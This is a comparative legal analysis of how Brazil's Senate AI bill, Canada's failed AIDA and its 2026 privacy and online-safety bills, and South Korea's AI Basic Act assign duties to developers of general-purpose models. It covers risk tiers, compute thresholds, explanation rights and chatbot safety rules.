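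One of the criteria is a high potential for "systemic" damage, for example to cybersecurity, which could let regulators reach systems that help attackers. But Article 15 refers to new cases of high-risk application, so it fits a product built to find weaknesses in company networks better than it fits a chatbot that can do this among many other things.

Senators removed another criterion at the last moment. On 3 December 2024, Gomes refused a request from Marcos Rogério to delete risks to the integrity of information, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria. He noted that the UN, UNESCO and the G20 had discussed information integrity. Two days later he agreed to the deletion. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he argued that nobody must be able to use the law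 against freedom of expression.

Gomes had already removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list, as Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas had asked. He considered that entry too vague. On 5 December he also accepted an article from Marcos Rogério meant to prevent the law from being interpreted in ways that restrict free expression. Under Marcos Rogério's proposed wording, only specific legislation could regulate the circulation of online content where that might affect expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. These changes make it hard for regulators to classify a chatbot as high-risk for spreading political falsehoods.

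### An assessment that most companies may skip

A company can find out its system's tier through a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment done before the system goes on sale or into use. The 2023 bill required one for every system and made the developer keep a record of it even if the system was not found to be high-risk. Mecias de Jesus wanted to remove these provisions. Gomes kept them but made the assessment optional and described it as good practice. In his report, he says he loosened the assessment rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom.

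Under Article 12, regulators may treat a company that carries out the assessment more favourably when setting penalties, or give it priority for certification. A sectoral authority can request an assessment, and the main regulator can move a system to another tier after hearing the company. But an authority first has to notice the system. If a company treats a system as ordinary without assessing it, the people affected may not learn that they had a right to an explanation.

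High-risk systems still need a full impact assessment before release, and the assessment must be updated regularly afterwards. It must cover risks and benefits to fundamental rights and measures to reduce the risks. Its conclusions are public, except for trade secrets. Gomes also cut what he called excessive requirements from this part, partly accepting amendments from Marcos Pontes, Laércio Oliveira, Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho, Mecias de Jesus and Marcos Rogério.

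### Duties for general-purpose and generative systems

The 2023 bill, introduced five months after ChatGPT launched, had only one sentence on general-purpose systems, which required their developers to include the intended purposes in the preliminary assessment. The developer of an all-purpose chatbot could therefore name a harmless general purpose and stay out of the high-risk tier, much as it could under the EU's original proposal.

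The Senate text has a separate section on general-purpose and generative AI. It defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model that is trained on large-scale data and can perform a wide variety of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. It defines generative AI as a model designed to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code.

The duties apply to "general-purpose and generative" systems, which could mean systems that are both or either. The drafting history favours "either", the broader reading, because Gomes accepted an amendment from Senator Alessandro Vieira to bring generative systems under duties that had covered only general-purpose ones. Even so, a model trained only on viral genomes would probably fall outside the section, as under the EU's rules, because genetic sequences are not obviously text in the ordinary sense.

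Article 29 makes the preliminary assessment, which is optional for other systems, compulsory for general-purpose systems. Developers must also document how they built the system. The assessment has to identify the expected levels of risk, including any systemic risk, and take into account the uses that the developer can reasonably expect. A chatbot company that never advertises its product for recruitment would still have to consider that use if it can expect employers to rank applicants with it. This test suits general-purpose systems better than one based on the developer's own description. But Article 29 has no rule for cases where some expected uses are high-risk and most are not.

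If the system has systemic risk, Article 30 requires the developer to do the following before releasing it commercially:

- describe the model;
- document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as appropriate and technically feasible;
- document the risks that remain after development and that it cannot mitigate;
- use only training data that was lawfully collected and processed, with adequate data governance;
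- publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to save energy and other resources and to reduce waste;
- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand.

Article 30 mostly requires documentation. It does not specify any tests, such as attempts to make the model misbehave, and it does not stop a developer from releasing a system with grave remaining risks, as long as the developer has recorded them. The bill is stricter with public authorities, which must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that an impact assessment finds in it.

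Gomes's draft lost a stronger duty on 5 December 2024. Article 31 would have required the developer of any generative system, with or without systemic risk, to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks before commercial release, including risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. Regulators could have demanded proof. Marcos Rogério asked for the article's deletion, and Gomes agreed for the same free-speech reasons he gave for changing the high-risk criteria. Free speech is an understandable reason for dropping the duty on information integrity, since an official might end up judging which statements are true, but it does not explain dropping the duties on fundamental rights and the environment.

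Amendments by Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira to limit the duties in this section to high-risk systems also failed. They would have exempted a chatbot with no listed use. Gomes replied that the text already confined the duties to systems with systemic risk. Article 30 does so, but the compulsory assessment and the duty to cooperate with other companies apply more widely.

Under the duty to cooperate in Article 32, a developer that offers its system as a basis for other companies' services, for instance through a programming interface, must help them reduce risks and respect people's rights for as long as it provides and supports the service. A recruitment software company could therefore ask the model's developer for help when an applicant demands an explanation. Gomes added the words "to the extent of their participation", so the developer would not have to answer for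 the software company's choices. The duty is probably less useful to a company that downloads a model and runs it without support.

Article 30 also applies to systems under free and open-source licences, whereas the EU exempts open models without systemic risk from some of its duties. But Article 30's duties apply before release "for commercial purposes", so a developer that gives its model away might argue that they don't cover it. Regulators may simplify the rules for open standards and formats outside the high-risk tier. Under Article 33, they can also simplify or waive any duty in the section, depending on the risk and the state of the technology.

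### Systemic risk without a compute threshold

Article 30 applies only to systems with systemic risk, which the bill defines in Article 4, XXX. In the Portuguese text quoted in Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), the definition covers potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system with a "significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". It does not mention training compute, the number of users, or how the model compares with the most advanced ones.

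The Brazilian definition easily covers discrimination. If a general-purpose model puts women at a disadvantage in many companies' recruitment tools, the effect on their rights is significant, even if the model is small and old. Under the EU's definition, a lawyer would also have to argue that the risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Brazilian definition can also cover a cheaply trained model that performs as well as an expensive one.

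The bill also covers catastrophic harm, though less directly. As under the Council of Europe convention, an attack on a region's electricity supply would count because it threatens the right to life. A developer could reach that conclusion in its preliminary assessment and would then have to document its tests. But the bill does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and a developer who thinks of rights mainly as protection from bias and privacy violations could easily overlook them. An attack on a single company's network is harder to classify, unless it exposes personal data or interrupts a service that people need.

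The lack of a threshold also leaves the first decision to the developer. In the EU, passing the compute threshold is enough to trigger the heavier duties. Under Article 29, the Brazilian developer assesses its own system and has an interest in finding no systemic risk. The regulator can reclassify the system later, but it would have to rely on a broad definition. Regulations could add more precise criteria. Without them, two developers of nearly identical chatbots could reach opposite but defensible conclusions.

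The bill's rule on serious incidents applies regardless of systemic risk. Article 42 requires AI companies to report serious security incidents, including those that endanger life or interrupt critical infrastructure, once the sectoral authority has set the deadline and criteria. Marcos Rogério wanted to remove serious violations of fundamental rights and harm to the democratic process from this rule, but Gomes refused. It is unclear whether a chatbot's developer would have to report an attack that a user planned with the chatbot's help, since the chatbot may have worked normally.

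### Research and testing before release

The bill excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still apply to that work, and tests in real conditions must comply with the bill. The Council of Europe convention has a similar exclusion.

The exclusion protects university research and spares companies from paperwork on prototypes they may abandon. But Brazil's regulator may not be told about a very capable model while its developer is training it, whereas in the EU the developer may have to notify the Commission at that stage. If someone stole the model during training, the developer would not yet have had to complete the documentation that Article 30 requires before commercial release.

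### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In September, the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil proposed changes to it, including a right to object to the use of one's personal data for training AI. Brazil's general data protection law already allows objections, but the organisation argues that they have little effect. Companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta changed their terms to use people's data by default, and the data protection authority could not keep up. The proposed right would do more for users of ordinary chatbots than Article 6 does, because it would apply in every risk tier.

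Gomes's draft of 3 December 2024 would have established the network of authorities that enforces the law, with the data protection authority as coordinator. The text the Senate passed only authorises the executive to establish the network. In December 2025, the executive introduced its own bill on the regulatory system. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create federal bodies, which probably explains both the change of wording and the separate bill.

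The Chamber missed planned votes on Bill 2338 in May 2026, and on 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote again. Motta said the Chamber was still drafting its text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill must return to the Senate if the deputies change it, so an agreement beforehand would save time. In July, Startupi reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Meanwhile, companies had to adapt to the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the campaign.

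Deputies have also returned to some of the rights that the Senate cut back. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data, and audits against discrimination. The bill could help the refused borrower, but the patient's difficulty would remain if "decision" does not cover a chatbot's answer.

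Copyright was still under discussion in August, when experts and government representatives called for a law that protects journalism and authors without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). On 1 October, days before the elections, Senado Notícias reported that Bill 2338 was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

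## Canada: from a high-impact systems bill to a right to privacy

Canada's government proposed risk tiers first and rights later, rather than combining them in one bill as Brazil's Senate did. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated a single tier of "high-impact" systems, but it died in Parliament in January 2025. In June 2026 the government introduced a privacy bill and an online safety bill instead of a new AI act. Parliament had passed neither by early December 2026.

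### One tier, and harm to one person at a time

The government tabled AIDA on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, whose other parts dealt with privacy. A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to mitigate the risks of "harm or biased output". According to the law firm BLG (2022), the company would also have had to notify the industry minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. The act would also have created a few offences, such as making available a system whose use causes serious harm.

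The 2022 text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, but it did define harm. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) reproduces the definition: physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. A separate category, biased output, covered output that disadvantages an individual without justification on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex.

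This wording fits well when a ranking tool marks down a job applicant because of their ethnic origin. It would not cover a company's own losses from a cyberattack, because "individual" in Canadian statutes ordinarily means a human being. If attackers shut down a region's electricity, the definition would cover the death of a patient whose hospital lost power and the food that spoiled in people's freezers, but not the damage to the grid or the regional economy.

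The definition didn't exclude a biological attack, since it injures individuals, but the act had no way of treating ten thousand deaths from one cause differently from ten thousand separate accidents. The definition also left out harm without an identifiable victim. If a flood of synthetic news stories leads voters to distrust an election result, nobody has necessarily lost health, property or money. A hiring tool that slightly lowers the scores of everyone with a certain dialect may do each of them too little harm to prove, even if the group loses a great deal. The loss of human control over an AI system would have counted only if it hurt people or was likely to.

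The original act also defined AI systems narrowly. In the definition quoted by the law firm AHBL, a system had to process "data related to human activities", so a model trained only on viral genomes might not have qualified.

### The seven classes of November 2023

The House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. That autumn the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, promised amendments, and the committee studying the bill asked to see them. His ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), supplied their full text and a guide on 28 November.

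Under the amendments, a system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall into one of seven classes:

- decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay and dismissal;
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and with what priority;
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
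- moderating or ranking content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which other rules already covered;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party to a case;
- assistance to police in law enforcement.

The cabinet could have changed the list by regulation, but it would have had to consider the severity and extent of possible harm, including harm to human rights and society, and whether other laws already dealt with it.

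The class for services was broad enough to cover someone refused a loan. The health class might have covered a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot, because the guide mentions systems that give health advice directly to Canadians over the internet. For an all-purpose chatbot, coverage would have depended on whether the developer intended it to give health advice. The ministry expected many developers to block high-impact uses. Developers that intended such a use would have had to meet the duties for high-impact systems as well as a new set for general-purpose systems.

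### Separate duties for general-purpose systems

The new set resembled the EU's model chapter, which legislators in Brussels were still negotiating. It applied to any AI system designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not thought of. There was no threshold for training compute or number of users. Before first releasing such a system, a developer would have had to:

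- follow rules on the data used to build it;
- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use;
- adopt measures against the resulting risks of harm or biased output, and test whether they worked;
- include features for human oversight;
- describe its abilities, limits and risks in plain language;
- make best efforts to let the public recognise text, images, audio or video as AI-generated, at most with the help of free software;
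- have a qualified third party assess whether it had met these requirements.

The third-party assessment went beyond what the amendments required before the release of a high-impact system. After release, the operator of a general-purpose system would have had to keep assessing its risks and have people oversee it. If the system had caused serious harm, or its safeguards were failing to prevent such harm, the operator would have had to report to a new AI and Data Commissioner and shut the system down until it had better safeguards. A developer that changed a system enough to alter its risks would have had to meet the release requirements again.

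These duties would have covered help with a cyberattack, because they applied to foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. But the amendments kept the old definition of harm. A developer would have had to assess "adverse impacts" in general but mitigate only harm to individuals and biased output. A developer that expected its chatbot to fill an election campaign with false stories would have had to record this, and perhaps label the output, but the act did not clearly require more. This is odd, because the ministry had justified the duties by citing society-wide risks such as disinformation.

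The amendments regulated standalone models more lightly. They required a developer that supplied a model for use in a high-impact system to meet data rules, address bias and write a "model card" describing the model. The ministry's guide describes the duty to address bias as also covering harm, but the proposed text mentions only bias. A company that published a model's weights without a chatbot could have argued that it was offering a model and not a system. It might then have had no duties, unless it intended the model for use in high-impact systems.

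### Objections and the government's replies

Critics objected that AIDA left too much to regulations. The list of classes partly addressed this complaint, and the government defended the remaining gaps as flexibility, since both the technology and its uses would change. That is a good reason to keep a specific watermarking method out of a statute, but the bill left out much more than that. Eight of the nine requirements for releasing a general-purpose system referred to regulations that did not yet exist, so members of Parliament could not tell even roughly how long the compulsory assessment would take a developer.

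They also complained that the government had consulted too little before tabling the act. Champagne pointed to the extensive feedback his officials had received since June 2022 and said the most consistent request was for clarity. The amendments show that the ministry listened, but this feedback came after it had drafted the act. By the time the new text arrived, the House had already voted on a version with no list of classes and no rules for general-purpose systems. At that vote, a New Democrat whose party supported the bill already expected it to need "a long list of amendments", according to openparliament.ca.

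The third complaint was that the commissioner would not be independent, because the commissioner would be a senior official in the industry ministry, which also promotes the industry. The amendments gave the commissioner the power to investigate companies, order audits and test systems, and required the commissioner to refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for it. But the commissioner stayed inside the ministry, so the conflict of interest remained, and only the minister could order a company to fix or withdraw a system. If the minister never appointed a commissioner, the minister would also exercise the commissioner's powers.

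Companies worried instead that AIDA could be more restrictive than the EU's AI Act, according to a technology lawyer quoted by Mach (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*. This concern was reasonable for general-purpose systems. The EU requires risk assessment and mitigation only for models with systemic risk, while the Canadian amendments would have required both for every general-purpose system, however small.

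Champagne warned in his letter that AI systems would go unregulated for many more years if Parliament did not pass AIDA. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. A voluntary code with similar provisions remained in place. Osman (2026), in *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit*, counts 46 signatories to the code, including Cohere and IBM, and reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised not to bring AIDA back.

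### The "AI for All" strategy

On 4 June 2026 the government published a national strategy called "AI for All", in which it promised privacy and online safety laws but no general AI act. The lawyer Max Jarvie told Mach that he thought the government had deliberately left a gap on responsible AI development to keep Canada at the forefront of the field. As a result, he thinks, Canada may have to deal with harms after they occur.

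The strategy acknowledges that AI will make "consequential decisions" in hiring, lending and health care, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*. Helen Hayes, a researcher at McGill University, told BetaKit that the strategy lacked independent safety audits and risk assessments focused on children. Amendments to AIDA would have required a third-party assessment of every general-purpose system, but not one focused on children.

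In an interim report that June, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology called for something closer to the lost bill, a comprehensive legal framework with risk-based testing before deployment and a regulator at arm's length from government. The committee left the threat of superintelligence (AI that surpasses overall human intelligence) for a later phase of its study. The government has not proposed a comprehensive framework in its bills.

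### Bill C-36: privacy as a fundamental right

Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) calls it the third attempt in six years to reform federal privacy law for companies. The bill recognises a fundamental right to privacy, which the law firm Gowling WLG describes as an interpretive principle. Courts and regulators would interpret the bill's other provisions in light of that right, but the right alone does not specify what a developer must do.

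The provisions on automated decisions are more concrete and would require a company to disclose information about the systems it uses, the criteria they apply and how people can challenge a decision. These duties concern significant matters affecting individuals, according to Canadian Government Executive's *Ottawa moves to modernize privacy rules for the AI era*. Someone refused a loan by an automated system would benefit, but a job applicant might not, because the bill's scope is similar to that of the current law, as Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) notes. The current law covers employment records mainly at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. Someone applying to a supermarket would probably have to rely on provincial law, whereas AIDA would have regulated the tool used to rank applicants if its maker sold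 it across provincial borders.

The bill also contains a right to have personal information deleted. Anna Keller, the dentist falsely accused by a chatbot, would face the same difficulty in using it as she would under the GDPR. Another provision may help developers by letting companies use some personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Canada's privacy commissioners found that OpenAI had no valid consent for data it scraped to train ChatGPT. Under C-36, a developer might argue that it did not need consent.

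The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* argues that many of the bill's supposed benefits, including the right of deletion, restate existing law. C-36 would also move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a new commission, which has revived the complaint about independence. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the cabinet would appoint the commission's members and that the commission would report to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting investment.

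Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) shows no debate on the bill after its introduction. The bill was still awaiting second reading in August, and no progress seems to have been reported since. It is not expected to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

### The digital safety bill and chatbots

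Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is further along and does have a division on chatbot services, though much of the public argument has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Under the definition in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot service must be publicly accessible in Canada, give human-like answers in conversation, and be "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained relationship with a user.

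This test depends on what a chatbot can do, not on its intended purpose. A developer that sells an all-purpose assistant for office work is covered if people can treat the assistant as a friend or therapist, unless the assistant's only purpose is one that regulations exempt. Among covered services, the duties apply only to those with enough users, a number that the cabinet will set for each type of chatbot, and to any smaller service that the cabinet designates because it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

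The operator of a regulated chatbot would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content, such as material that encourages a child to harm themselves. The operator would also have to guard against behaviour such as pretending to be human or manipulating users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people. If a user expresses an intent to kill themselves or someone else, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a person.

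That last duty follows a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, after which it emerged that OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account for misuse connected with violence. C-34 would also require the new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should alert the police.

The bill offers only limited help to a patient who asks a chatbot about symptoms. It addresses a chatbot that poses as a doctor and gives advice on that basis, but not one that openly identifies itself as AI and gives a wrong diagnosis.

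The bill's definition of harmful content covers some catastrophic misuse, though this coverage is largely incidental. Terrorism content includes providing skills so that someone can commit an attack, so instructions for releasing a pathogen could qualify. But the attack must have a political, religious or ideological purpose. A criminal who asks for help shutting down a power grid to collect a ransom has no such purpose, and a chatbot may be unable to tell what a user's purpose is.

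Responsibility lies with whoever operates the service. Mehta (2026), in *Who controls the chatbot?*, points out that who counts as the operator depends on how the service is built. A developer that runs its own chatbot is clearly an operator, but one that only supplies the model for another company's chatbot probably isn't.

As with AIDA, much depends on future regulations. The law professor Michael Geist reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that one government MP defended this reliance on regulations by claiming that a bill settling every issue would run to 1,500 pages. An opposition MP cited the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), by 5 December 2026 the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was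 due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill is likely to pass the Commons in some form.

### What a model developer would owe

| | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Bill C-36 | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Releasing or running a system designed for many purposes | Handling personal data in commercial activity | Operating a public chatbot with enough users, or one that the cabinet designates |
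| Main duties | Assess foreseeable uses, mitigate and test, obtain a third-party assessment, monitor after release | Have consent or an exception for using personal data, answer deletion requests, explain its own significant automated decisions | Limit harmful content and behaviour, respond to crises, submit a safety plan |
| If it only supplies a model to others | Data and bias duties, if the model is for high-impact systems | The same duties for any personal data it handles | Probably none |
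| Help with an attack on a power grid | Mitigate foreseeable harm to individuals | No duty to test for it | Covered only if the help counts as harmful content, for example terrorism content |

The two 2026 bills together would place a substantial burden on a company such as OpenAI, which builds models and runs a popular chatbot. They would protect lonely teenagers better than AIDA's general language would have. A developer that only sells access to a model would have few obligations beyond privacy law. Neither bill would require it to assess, before release, what the model could help an attacker do. AIDA would have required this of anyone releasing a general-purpose system, but only for harm to individuals and only in the detail eventually set by regulation.

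## South Korea's AI Basic Act: three separate tracks

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, reports that lawmakers describe 80 to 90% of the law as industrial promotion. The regulatory part has three tracks, each with its own trigger, so a system can fall under more than one.

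| Track | Trigger | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | Offering a product or service that uses generative or high-impact AI | The company that provides it to users | Tell users in advance that it uses AI; label generated content |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Use in a listed area, with possible significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights | Developers and the companies that provide services with their AI | Manage risks, plan explanations, protect users, ensure human oversight, keep records |
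| High-performance AI (Article 32) | At least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, plus two further conditions | Mainly the developer that trained the system | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to incidents |

### What the enforcement decree contains

The act leaves many details, including the compute threshold, to a decree that the president signed on 21 January 2026. Published accounts of the decree conflict. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, the final text contains only starting dates, the repeal of an older regulation and transitional rules, and omits the drafted provisions on transparency and safety. If so, the safety track would have no compute threshold.

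That is very probably a mistake. The account cites only the decree's supplementary provisions, which follow the main articles in Korean legislation. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), published three weeks after the decree took effect, cites articles between 23 and 29 of the decree on transparency, safety, high-impact AI and foreign companies. Article 24 contains the threshold. Another Digital Policy Alert entry mentions an appendix listing digital medical devices, which a purely transitional decree would hardly need.

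### When a use is high-impact

In the Georgetown research center CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the areas listed in the act's definitions include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions about public services, and student assessment in schools. The list also covers judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as those in hiring and lending. The government can add areas by decree.

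A system in a listed area is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Companies must judge this before launch, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm their judgment. Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains that human review matters greatly in many sectors under the ministry's guidelines. For example, an AI system that ranks job applicants is generally not high-impact if a manager with proper authority seriously examines the ranking and makes the final choice, but it probably is if the manager merely approves the ranking.

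This makes sense as a measure of the AI's influence. But the company selling a recruitment tool may not know how carefully each employer's managers will read its rankings, and an applicant is even less likely to find out. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), wants clearer criteria for such cases. Kang also finds it unclear whether the entry on hiring and lending covers insurance pricing, automated investment and personnel decisions after hiring.

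The duties for high-impact AI depend on the stage of the system's life cycle. For example, the developer identifies risks in design and training, while the company that provides the service identifies risks that arise in use. The service company can adopt the developer's measures on risk, explanation and user protection if it has not materially changed the system. It is still responsible for its own human oversight and must keep its own records for five years.

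### One recruitment service on three tracks

Shin & Kim mention a company that develops generative AI and uses it to provide loan screening. It is both a developer and a deployer, and its AI is both generative and high-impact. A recruitment service could fall under the third track as well. Suppose a company trains a language model with more than 10^26 FLOP and sells a service in which the model ranks applicants and writes a short report on each:

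- The reports are generated text, so the company must label them and tell its users that the service runs on AI.
- The ranking is an evaluation for employment, so the service is high-impact unless human review takes it out of the category.
- The model passes the compute threshold, so the company also has the safety duties if the model meets the other two conditions.

Suppose a small software company builds the same recruitment service on someone else's model. It has the transparency duties, and the guidelines treat it as a developer of high-impact AI because it has integrated a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. It may also take on safety duties. According to Eichen, these can pass to a company that substantially modifies a high-performance system, for example by integrating it with high-impact AI. The small company could then have to manage the risks of one of the world's largest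 models. The EU's 2021 proposal had a similar weakness.

The act gives much less protection to a patient who types symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot. The company must tell the patient that the chatbot uses AI, unless this is already obvious. The high-impact duties apply only if the chatbot counts as part of health care or as a medical device.

### What 10^26 operations means

The safety track applies to a system that meets all three conditions in the decree: it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it is likely to have widespread and significant impacts on fundamental rights. Eichen's version of the last condition also includes impacts on life and safety.

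Several English accounts misstate the first condition, a cumulative compute threshold, as a speed. Lee gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second and explains the unit as a measure of a computer's speed. Eichen also writes "per second", although the same sentence refers to cumulative compute. The confusion arises partly because the final "s" in "FLOPs" can mark a plural, while "FLOPS" usually means operations per second. Shin & Kim describe a cumulative total, as does 윤 (2026) in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*.

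A data centre performing 10^20 operations per second would reach a total of 10^26 after a million seconds, or less than twelve days. To perform 10^26 operations every second, it would have to be a million times faster, which is far beyond any existing computer, so the safety track would cover nothing if the threshold were read as a rate.

Training a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The ministry took into account that American rules also use 10^26.

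In September 2025, when the decree was still a draft, the government's position was that no Korean or foreign model met the compute standard, though it expected such models to appear, according to Asia Business Daily. There seem to be no later reports of officials saying that a particular model has met it. Some models may fall under this track by now, because more than a year has passed and developers have released much more capable models. The other two conditions add uncertainty, because a developer whose model passes 10^26 FLOP could still argue that it is behind the state of the art or unlikely to affect rights widely.

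Unlike the EU's model rules, the three conditions don't require a model to be general-purpose. A model trained only on viral genomes could therefore qualify, but only if its developer used as much compute as it takes to train the largest language models.

### Safety duties across the life cycle

Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and to set up a system for managing them. The developer must submit the results to the science minister. Eichen's account adds much more detail about each step:

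1. **Identification.** The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and adversarial ("red-team") tests. It updates its findings every quarter.
2. **Assessment.** A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams considers how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is.
3. **Mitigation.** The developer deals with risks in order of severity and likelihood, with stricter internal approval for the more serious ones. It then repeats the assessment to check whether the measures worked.
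4. **Incident response.** The developer monitors for incidents such as serious malfunctions, loss of control and physical harm from outputs. It reports an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, with further reports due within seven and fifteen days.

The developer submits documents on these measures within three months of determining that its system meets the conditions, and again within a month if a modification increases the risk or the developer discovers new risks. Eichen's account combines the decree with guidelines that do not bind courts, so a developer that misses one of these deadlines has not necessarily broken the law.

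These duties could cover help with a cyberattack, because the developer must look for possible misuse and test for it. They are also more demanding than Brazil's, which mostly require a developer to document its own tests. But the three-month period begins only when the developer makes its determination, whereas the EU's two-week notice period depends only on compute. The Korean ministry may therefore learn of a dangerous model much later than the EU would.

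Most companies that train such models are foreign. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had at least 1 trillion won in revenue the previous year, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of more than a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year. The representative's tasks include submitting the results of the safety measures.

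### What affected people can demand

Article 3 states the principle that people affected by AI should be able to obtain an explanation. The English version by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) places it under the heading "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities". None of the sanctions that Shin & Kim describes applies to a breach of this principle, so an applicant probably cannot enforce the principle on its own.

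The duties for high-impact AI are more concrete. The law firm Cooley reports that companies must provide a "meaningful explanation" of a system's results and the main criteria behind them, along with a summary of the training data. Eichen adds that this applies only as far as technically feasible. The company providing the service must publish how people can request an explanation, and the ministry can order a company to correct a breach. A rejected job applicant can ask for an explanation, but depends on the ministry if the company refuses or gives a useless answer. Under the draft decree, the ministry could also decline to investigate a complaint if it thought the person was acting for personal gain, and it could easily suspect that of an applicant who still wants the job.

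Some affected people may not learn that a company used AI. The act defines users as those who receive an AI product or service, and users have no duties. An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants could be the user. The supplier would then tell the employer about the AI, but nobody would have to tell the applicants.

Kang sees a similar problem with a bank that builds its own AI to screen loans. The bank provides its customers with loans but not the AI, so it might claim to be neither a developer nor a deployer under the act. Kang wants the government to rule out this reading. The Federation of Korean Industries has the opposite worry. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that the federation has proposed 19 changes to the law and objects that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI services for outside customers. The notice and labelling rules do exempt AI that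 a company uses solely for its internal business, but loan screening affects people outside the bank. A test based on whom the AI affects would settle the matter better than one based on where it runs.

Article 35 of the act also requires companies to "make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights, though Shin & Kim describe the assessment as something companies "may" do. It identifies the people and constitutional rights at risk, estimates how serious the effects could be and records measures to reduce them. Government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed, which gives companies selling to public bodies a commercial reason to do an assessment that a company selling recruitment software to supermarkets doesn't have. The ministry would also find it hard to punish such a company for making a weak effort.

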